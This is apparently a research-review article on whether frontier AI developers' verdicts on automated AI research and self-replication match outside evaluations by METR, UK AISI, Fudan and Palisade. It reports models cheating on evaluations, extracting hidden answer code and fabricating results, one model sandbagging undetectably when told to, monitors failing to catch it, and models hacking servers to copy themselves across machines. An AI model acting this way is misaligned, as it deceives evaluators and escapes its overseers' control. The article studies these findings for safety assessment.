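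The evidence for acceleration was mixed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. But on the AECI, Anthropic's Opus models were on the trend line from earlier models. Only the Mythos models were above it, by several months, and Anthropic did not believe that AI had caused that jump. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile such a straight line with the acceleration that Anthropic reported and that he thought he saw. His best guess was that the growing difficulty of progress partly offset the acceleration, a situation that Anthropic had excluded from its threshold in July.

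Anthropic played down what a crossing would mean, calling the doubling a "potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". It most feared compounding progress that would multiply effective scale by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Effective scale combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, and in the company's illustration it grows 9-fold in an ordinary year.

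The danger is closer than these numbers make it look. At 9-fold a year, three ordinary years multiply effective scale by 729, so a thousandfold increase in one year is only slightly more than three years of progress in one. Ten-billionfold growth would be about ten and a half years of progress in one. The warning threshold would be a speedup of 2, and the regime Anthropic fears would begin at about 3.1. The 9-fold rate is only an illustration, and a different rate would change the 3.1 figure, but a company unsure whether it has passed 2 has little room for error.

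### The public and private versions

In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It considered "roughly two" a more informative description than the public wording, "less than two". Both are accurate, but "less than two" would also be accurate if the figure were 1.2, and a reader who knew only that the speedup was significant and below two could easily have imagined a figure between 1.2 and 1.97.

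The private version also gives some support to Anthropic's wording. Anthropic estimated slightly under two and suspected that its estimate was too high, so it should have thought it more likely than not that it was below the threshold. "Not yet" was a fair summary of that best guess, but it left out that Anthropic also considered the opposite answer plausible, which the public did not learn in August.

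### METR's verdict on the July models

METR published its review on November 5, after reading the private report and a large amount of other nonpublic data. It agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR could consistently agree with Anthropic about the risk and disagree about the threshold. A company can double its pace of progress and still be some way from losing control of it, and an early warning is useful only if it arrives before the risk is high. METR's agreement about risk therefore does not support Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold, and disputing that conclusion does not mean METR thought Anthropic was running a dangerous system in July.

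METR's word, "plausible", is weaker than "likely", and METR did not conclude that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had also used "plausible" privately. The two organisations were therefore much closer than their public statements suggest, and Anthropic's private version may differ more from its public version than from METR's review.

### METR's assessment for October

On the same day, METR published the results of its eleven-week study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research by October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment.

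The evidence went well beyond benchmark scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. The public can examine little of this because Anthropic had most of the informative parts redacted, telling METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

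The main remaining public evidence is the AECI ratio of 1.9, which has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. A ratio of 1.1 would mean there was almost no acceleration to explain, while a ratio of 2.9 would mean Anthropic was well past its threshold.

Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent system card for one of its smaller Haiku models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend, because the later scores continued along the steeper line. Outsiders who can test only released models would therefore have tended to underestimate the acceleration, however carefully they worked.

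METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought progress was probably about twice as fast, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and guessed that its share of the current acceleration was about 80%. METR also observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent the pace from rising further. The last clause of Anthropic's rule requires that further acceleration seem likely. Failing to find a bottleneck is only moderate evidence of that, and Anthropic had the analysis of individual bottlenecks redacted.

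The estimate is limited evidence about the threshold for two reasons. Anthropic's rule concerns its models' capabilities as a whole, while METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, at which AI is strongest. If progress on vaguer work has been slower, overall progress may not have doubled. The AECI ratio is also averaged over a year, so we can't use it to determine whether the pace passed 2 in July, in October or not at all.

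### Two later readings of the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than her colleagues. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote, "It looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." This was her own opinion, based on METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy. She did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts. She compared the doubled pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and noted that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration.

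Cotra then worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Anthropic's example illustrates her reasoning. In it, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, which makes 9-fold growth together. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Using other assumptions, Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual, and she widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

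Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not supply more of it just by working faster. Cotra assumes, in a simple model, that labour and experiments matter equally and that output depends on the square root of each. If experiments stay the same, labour has to quadruple to double output and rise 9-fold to triple it. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she arrives at a speedup of perhaps 10-fold for the researchers, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

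Cotra's model also helps explain why Anthropic's plot of progress looked steady in February, even though its staff gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. If labour doubles in the model, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress in Anthropic's illustration is only about 1.2 times as fast. An increase that small would be hard to see on a noisy plot, so the staff's estimate and the plot may both have been accurate.

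Cotra's argument also gives anyone who finds it implausible that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the company's progress. Part of the rise would then have to come from more computing power, more staff or models better tuned to benchmarks. The square-root model is also crude, and Cotra stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

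A few days earlier, Anthropic itself had written in the filing for its public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration. This is a marked change from August, though it still implies that the company had not yet met the threshold in early November. It is hard to know how much weight to give the statement, because a company selling shares has a legal interest in mentioning anything that might later hurt investors, even an unlikely crossing of the threshold, and a commercial interest in appearing to improve its products very fast. Both motives were weaker when Anthropic wrote its August report.

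### Where the difference comes from

Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2, or to tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on in July. In Anthropic's illustration, effective scale grows about 76-fold in a year at a speedup of 1.97 and 81-fold at a speedup of 2. METR's confidence interval for the October ratio corresponds to growth of anywhere from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

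The estimate is so close to the threshold that the answer depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic gave its best guess, while METR asked only whether a crossing was plausible. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company *determines* that it is, which is consistent with using a best guess. But Anthropic also described the threshold as an early warning, and METR's more cautious standard fits that purpose better, because a warning given only once a crossing is more likely than not will often come late.

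The wording of the rule is also open to interpretation, and not every interpretation favours METR's reading. METR's central figures for October are a doubled pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. If those figures are right and the earlier pace was 1, other causes would have raised it to 1.2 without AI. A pace of 2 is then twice the historical rate but only 1.67 times the rate Anthropic would have had without AI, and the July wording requires double both. On this reading, if AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the company would need an overall speedup of about 2.7 to cross the threshold. That is well above METR's central estimate, though within the range that would not have surprised METR.

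This is a very literal reading, and Anthropic may not have intended it. The rule includes a separate test of whether automation is plausibly a *substantial* cause of the doubling, which would be odd if the company had already subtracted every other cause. The "rate we'd expect" might instead mean an ordinary forecast from past trends. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if so, but doubtful on the literal reading. Readers could therefore accept every number in METR's assessment and still disagree about whether the models had reached the threshold.

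Timing also explains some of the apparent conflict. Cotra was judging the situation in October, while Anthropic had been judging July. In between, newer internal models had continued the steeper trend on the AECI, which made it harder to treat Mythos as a one-off jump. The August report included only one internal model that clearly surpassed Mythos 5, and it was only about a month of progress ahead on that index. Anthropic had weaker grounds in August for declaring that the threshold had been crossed than METR had in November, and it would be unfair to count the later evidence against its earlier verdict. METR's review of the July models avoids most of this problem, although METR also had the later data when it wrote.

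In August, Anthropic privately read its evidence almost as METR did, but the sentence it published omitted the possibility that the threshold had been crossed. That omission made the models look safer. Under Anthropic's policy, its Risk Reports should be "direct, candid, and informative" about how it sees the risks, and the published sentence fell short of that standard.

Anthropic may have withheld its exact estimate because competitors could learn something from it. It is harder to see how they could have used the bare admission that a doubling was plausible. But there is little sign of a wider effort to hide the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR the version containing the admission, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Still, anyone who had only the public report in August would have thought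 a threshold crossing less likely than Anthropic did.

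## How do the verdicts of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers compare with outside tests?

Outside Anthropic, the best comparisons come from three OpenAI models that METR tested between August 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI and METR both reached reassuring conclusions about each model, but they answered different questions. OpenAI ruled out its High threshold for self-improvement, which is equivalent to every researcher having a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. (OpenAI put even GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from September 2026, below High, which implies the same verdict for all three.) METR asked whether the models could bring about something much more dramatic, so we can't use its findings to judge whether OpenAI was right about High.

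### GPT-5

METR examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. In a later summary, METR said that further "incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or what it calls rogue replication (self-replication beyond human control). METR counts research as automated here if AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion.

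METR's line probably lies between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. In Cotra's simple model, progress roughly doubles in pace when researchers work about ten times as fast, but OpenAI's speed condition for Critical requires progress to be five times as fast. An AI system could therefore cross METR's line without meeting that condition. It could also reach High by being a good assistant to each researcher, without coming near METR's line.

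METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 26 minutes for 80%. It also used an AI monitor to review the model's written reasoning. This review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to establish that the measurements weren't misleading.

The conclusion covered later models only if their development was incremental, which METR defined as an improvement no greater than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this definition risked making the forecast circular, because it would cover only models that turned out not to be much more capable. Even at the time, METR expected that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

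### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and found it to be a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5. Across 170 tasks, its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 30 minutes. Like GPT-5, the model also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours.

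This time METR based its forecast on calendar time and projected how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. It estimated a range of growth rates from past models and started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most ways of doing the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and confidential information from OpenAI made it more comfortable with that limit.

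A horizon below 20 hours doesn't by itself rule out a tenfold speedup. METR reasoned that, in at least some areas, checking AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. As long as people have to do this checking, the speedup in those areas can't reach tenfold, however fast the model writes. A tenfold speedup would require engineering with almost no oversight, which METR did not expect of models that would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

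METR also argued that models do worse in real work than on benchmarks. It cited its randomized trial from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The trial had 16 participants and tested tools that were already several generations old, so it only modestly supports a forecast about 2026. By then METR was running a larger version with around 40 developers.

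METR's handling of doubtful results made little difference to its conclusion. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks as well would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

OpenAI's assurances mattered more. The company told METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It was also working quickly. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, so it collected new results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

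METR said its conclusion would apply for six months "if trends hold", and it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. It agreed with OpenAI that the current model was not dangerous in this respect, but did not extend that conclusion to models that departed from the trend.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, METR's tests no longer produced a usable number. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests.

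The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Under its usual rule, which counts them as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range the task suite can measure reliably. The choice between failure and success changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 24, compared with about 1.4 for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

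None of these scoring rules is obviously right. Scoring cheating as failure could underrate a model that was able to solve the task honestly, while scoring it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. Because METR applied OpenAI's own rule, this is the closest of the three cases to a direct comparison. But a model can fall far short of a superhuman research scientist and still deserve a High rating, and METR's stated verdict does not cover that rating.

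METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. These are sensible reasons to doubt that it had jumped to Critical. However, OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so METR's verdict was only partly independent of the company's evidence. Reasoning from the long-term trend would also be least reliable if the model had departed from that trend.

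OpenAI and METR agreed that GPT-5.6 had cheated. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's system card, the trade publication R&D World reported. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these fairly overt faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

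That comfort might not extend to the next model. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior would be "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR also offered no new six-month forecast of capabilities.

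GPT-5.6 Sol's results also don't show whether the November forecast was right. The model appeared shortly after the forecast period ended, and its time horizon was below the 20-hour limit under METR's usual scoring rule but far above it under either of the other rules.

METR's overall conclusion stayed reassuring from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol while its measurements became less informative. Anthropic's verdict in its sabotage reports also held steady as its evidence of the models' limits weakened. METR had no product to release and still kept its verdict, so an unchanged verdict on weaker evidence is not in itself a sign of a developer's leniency. But METR said plainly how weak its measurement had become, and a developer that did not disclose such a weakness would deserve less trust. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and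 METR warned readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) rates the model Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical risks, but below High for self-improvement. OpenAI based the self-improvement rating on five tests it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol because its older tests were saturated or contained unsolvable problems.

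The test most like ordinary research work consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of solving 32 of them. In another test, the model had to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. In a third, it had to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one high-end chip, where the best human solution cuts the training time by about 72%. The other two tests were improving an existing model within five hours and solving 72 machine-learning problems in the style of public competitions.

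The debugging test is the only one for which OpenAI stated that Astra stayed below the pass mark for High. The company reported that Astra performed "strongly" on low-level code and beat GPT-5.6 Sol at training a small model, but added that success on a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a frontier training run.

The inference from the debugging score to the verdict is open to dispute. OpenAI stressed that Astra solved only some of the problems. Somebody at OpenAI eventually fixed every bug in the set, often after days of work, but a good mid-career engineer given the same 41 might not fix them all either. High requires the equivalent of such an engineer, so a score of 78% could be above or below that standard, depending on what the engineer would score. However, debugging is only one part of an engineer's job, and a model could be excellent at it and still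 be a poor assistant overall.

OpenAI also cautioned that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompting or tools might bring out more. A low score can therefore rule out an ability only if the testers got close to the model's best performance. When evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to address this problem by testing other setups, examining failed runs and projecting an upper limit.

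OpenAI's experiments suggest that deliberate underperformance by Astra would also be hard to detect. OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a software-engineering benchmark, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they aren't evidence that it held back on the self-improvement tests. But METR had relied partly on written reasoning to check that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were doing their best, and that check would be much less reliable for Astra.

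OpenAI reported no outside test in its section on self-improvement, so this verdict on Astra cannot be compared with an outside one. Outside organizations did test the model in other areas. SecureBio, a nonprofit, examined its biological abilities, and the security company Irregular examined its hacking. Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested whether malicious text could hijack it. The UK AI Security Institute studied whether people could monitor its reasoning and found that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is also a time horizon, but it measures unwritten reasoning rather than long independent work.

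Three days after publishing the card, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of developing an "automated research intern", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a strict definition of the goal, which required the system to be autonomous. OpenAI could consistently announce an intern while ruling out the equivalent of a mid-career engineer, because an intern is more junior. Two months later, OpenAI rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High. This suggests that the September model may have been fairly close to the threshold, where an outside judgment would have been most useful, but it doesn't show that the September verdict was wrong.

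### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. Its two levels for AI research still concern acceleration and automation. The company also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level.

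Google based its earlier verdicts on its own reading of tests. In 2025, it concluded from RE-Bench that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed its threshold for autonomy, according to the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted database of what companies disclose about their AI agents. RE-Bench is a suite of AI research tasks designed by METR, an outside evaluator, but Google decided what the result meant. METR separately evaluated the abilities of a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not judge whether the model had crossed Google's threshold.

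Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) again treated machine-learning research as one of four areas of severe risk. Google had outsiders test the model but did not name them, and Zvi Mowshowitz objected that he saw no way to verify that they were trustworthy. He argued that known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release. Without their names, readers cannot find out whether the testers agreed with Google's conclusions or even examined autonomy.

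The most recent verdict concerns Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026. FutureSearch, an outside forecaster, reports that the model card lists both the automation and the acceleration levels as "CCL not reached". It also judged that Google was "significantly short" of its alert thresholds, and gave a roughly 31% chance that the company would report crossing one before the end of 2027. FutureSearch drew on Google's own card and did not test the model, so its agreement adds no new evidence about what Argon can do.

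Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research "end-to-end", but it also finds that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings are compatible. Suppose AI does 40% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 60% unchanged. The whole project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, a speedup of just under 1.6. Some readers would call that significant, although it is well below the factor of two in Anthropic's rule, so the first finding depends heavily on what "significant" means.

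Google's report has a section on independent external testing for each of three misuse risks (weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation), but its assessment of AI research has none. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Google's internal models as of early 2026, but it pooled the findings on all four companies. It found that agents at these companies could complete some easily checked software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at work requiring strategic judgment. METR's report predates Gemini 4 Argon, so it cannot confirm or contradict Google's verdict on that model.

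Google's finding contrasts with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by the same autumn. Google's research may really have sped up less, perhaps because its staff use AI differently. Or Google may have measured acceleration differently or read similar evidence more leniently. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to examine Google's internal data as closely as METR examined Anthropic's.

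### Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers

Most other developers have published even less to compare with outside tests. By 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but a company can have a policy without publishing a verdict on automated research.

xAI, the maker of Grok, does publish safety assessments. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) keeps this division and assesses dangerous abilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. Automated research is not among them. xAI treats loss of control as a matter of how the model behaves, and a well-behaved model could still be capable of automating research. METR tested Grok 4 in 2025, but there is no xAI verdict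 on this ability to set beside METR's results.

Less is known about Meta. When it released Llama 4 in 2025, AI safety experts criticized the model card, which Fortune described as similar in length and detail to the short card Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's pooled findings do not show how Meta's internal models compared with the other companies', and Meta is not known to have published a verdict on automated research.

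In 2025 METR evaluated models from two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking from a third, Moonshot AI. None of the three companies is known to have published a judgment on whether those models reached a threshold for autonomy. Without those judgments, METR's measurements give a rough estimate of how capable the models were but can't be used to determine whether the developers read evidence leniently.

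These gaps extend to related risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies, lists "None" for some developers under tests of deception and scheming, behaviors that affect whether an autonomous model would stay under control.

A rule-out that no outsider has judged is not evidence of agreement. If outsiders had judged three of ten rule-outs and accepted all three, reporting ten agreements would more than triple the apparent evidence. The published cases may also not be typical, because developers largely control who can test a model before its release. A company that expected an unwelcome judgment could choose not to invite one, although there is no evidence that any of these companies did so.

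| Model | Developer's verdict on AI research | Outside verdict | Level of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Below High | METR: incremental successors unlikely to automate research | None visible, but the thresholds differ |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Below High | METR: low risk for six months if trends hold | None visible, but the thresholds differ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Below High | METR: below Critical, with no robust time horizon | None on Critical; no verdict on High |
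| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Below High | None reported on self-improvement | Missing data |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Autonomy threshold not crossed | Capability test by METR, no verdict on Google's threshold | Missing data |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Neither level reached | None known | Missing data |
| Grok 4 (2025) | None known | Capability test by METR | Missing data |
| Meta's internal models (early 2026) | None known | METR: findings pooled across four companies | Missing data |
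| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI models (2025) | None known | Capability tests by METR | Missing data |

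## Do government institutes and academic groups find more autonomy than developers report?

One academic group has explicitly reported more autonomy than developers did. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two freely available AI models could copy themselves without human help. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models posed little risk of this. This is the clearest public disagreement between developers and outsiders over autonomy, but the two sides tested different models on different tasks. Government institutes have published a good deal about what models can do on their own, but very little about whether any model has crossed a developer's threshold.

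### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested one version each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They chose these models because anyone can download the weights. OpenAI's o1 ran only on OpenAI's servers, so a "copy" of it would have stopped working as soon as OpenAI switched off the original.

The researchers connected each model to a control program that let it run commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. They told it to replicate itself on the same machine and then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if, at the end, a copy of both the model and its control program was running, worked like the original and did not depend on it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model server as the suspected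 cause of a conflict, which ended the run. Neither model refused the instruction in any trial. The researchers had first seen a model copy itself between two machines on a local network, but ran these trials on one isolated machine for safety.

A few months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves at least once in ten trials. Two of them succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a sealed software environment that behaves much like another machine. The model had to log in to the container, transfer its files, work out which software was missing and start the copy within two hours.

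OpenAI and Google had attributed their models' failures to poor planning, problem-solving and persistence. Because weaker models had now succeeded, Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies' tests "appear to inadequately elicit the maximal capabilities" of the models. They also criticised the companies for not describing their test set-ups in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

### How hard was the task?

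The tasks were not equally hard, which undermines the accusation. In both Fudan studies, the model's folder already held scripts for starting the model server and the control program, along with a list of required software. In the second study, the researchers also supplied the login details for the new container and made sure it had enough computing power.

OpenAI's two relevant tasks were to set up a container that ran a small open model behind an interface compatible with OpenAI's own, and to write a web server that checked its users through the Bitcoin network. OpenAI reported that o1 did well on many of the smaller steps. When staff read the attempts that seemed to pass, they found that the model had left out major parts without saying so, for instance by running an easier model than the one they had specified, so OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes. A model could therefore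 pass Fudan's test and fail OpenAI's without either group misreading its results.

Critics also objected that copying a working installation into a waiting container is a routine programming job, and that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. To survive outside a test, they argued, a model would have to pay for machines or break into them, then keep running while people tried to remove it. In their first paper, Pan and colleagues left such scenarios to future work.

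In the second, the researchers replied that acquiring computers is a separate ability from replicating, and that a model may not need that ability. Users increasingly give AI agents access to other machines, and an agent might come across a password while reading files. The researchers also removed basic software from the target container, blocked its network ports or left it too little disk space, and Qwen 2.5 still copied itself.

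The point about access is fair, but it doesn't justify the claim that models had crossed a red line. The phrase comes from a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the main Fudan trials, a researcher told the model to copy itself and gave it somewhere to do so. OpenAI's top level for autonomy at the time was also much more demanding. One way to reach it was to survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instruction, and the Fudan models showed one part of that ability.

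Neither Meta nor Alibaba appears to have published a verdict on whether these models could replicate themselves, so we can't compare developer and outside verdicts on the same model here either. The studies do undermine the developers' explanation for their models' failures. In the Fudan logs, weaker models revised their plans over some thirty steps and recovered from most of their errors, so a general lack of planning or persistence was probably not what held the stronger models back.

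### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took almost the opposite approach in *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, which split replication into four abilities and tested each one separately. To replicate, a model would need to get hold of its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without people regaining control. AISI wrote 20 families of tasks for these abilities and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could.

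None of the seven frontier models AISI tested could do all the tasks. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when AISI counted just the hardest version of each task. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they struggled to pass identity checks, get past realistic defences around model weights, and set up copies that would keep running.

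A score of 50% here means an even chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time reaches that score, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. A rogue model that failed an identity check might not get another nine attempts. AISI found that the newest models did many of the subtasks reliably, but the 15-out-of-20 result doesn't show this by itself.

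AISI also cautioned that a model that fails some of the components probably can't replicate, but that passing them all doesn't prove it can. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, and one try at each, would complete the whole sequence only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). RepliBench is therefore better suited to ruling replication out than to showing that a model can do it. The Fudan tests, by contrast, run from start to finish but leave out most of the obstacles.

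*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates Fudan's second study as weak evidence that models could replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they could not. It labels the overall case "Speculative", which describes the evidence rather than estimating a probability. It also treats the two studies as conflicting, but both findings can be true. In early 2025, some models could copy a working installation to a machine that someone had prepared for them, but none could do everything needed to survive alone.

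Other academic results from that year were also mixed. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested models in two scenarios. In one, the model ran an overloaded service and could legitimately make more copies to handle the load. In the other, the model faced termination and had to escape, and many models never succeeded.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, AISI's own test suite. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models were much better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on computers and remaining there. AISI thought that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. Its view is much closer to the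 developers' than to Fudan's.

### Where replication stands in 2026

AISI announced no newer replication figures in its posts up to the end of October 2026. The best recent numbers come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) partly answered the objection about prepared machines by requiring the model to find a security flaw in a server, break in, copy a set of weights across and start them running. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries.

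| Model | Released | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Refusals matter most for GPT-5.4, which declined the task in 46 of 82 runs. A low rate across all runs may reflect good safety training, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed that training.

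The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure whether they can break in and set up a model, but not whether they can steal weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. The open models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it was given one prompt and spread from its first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine without further human help.

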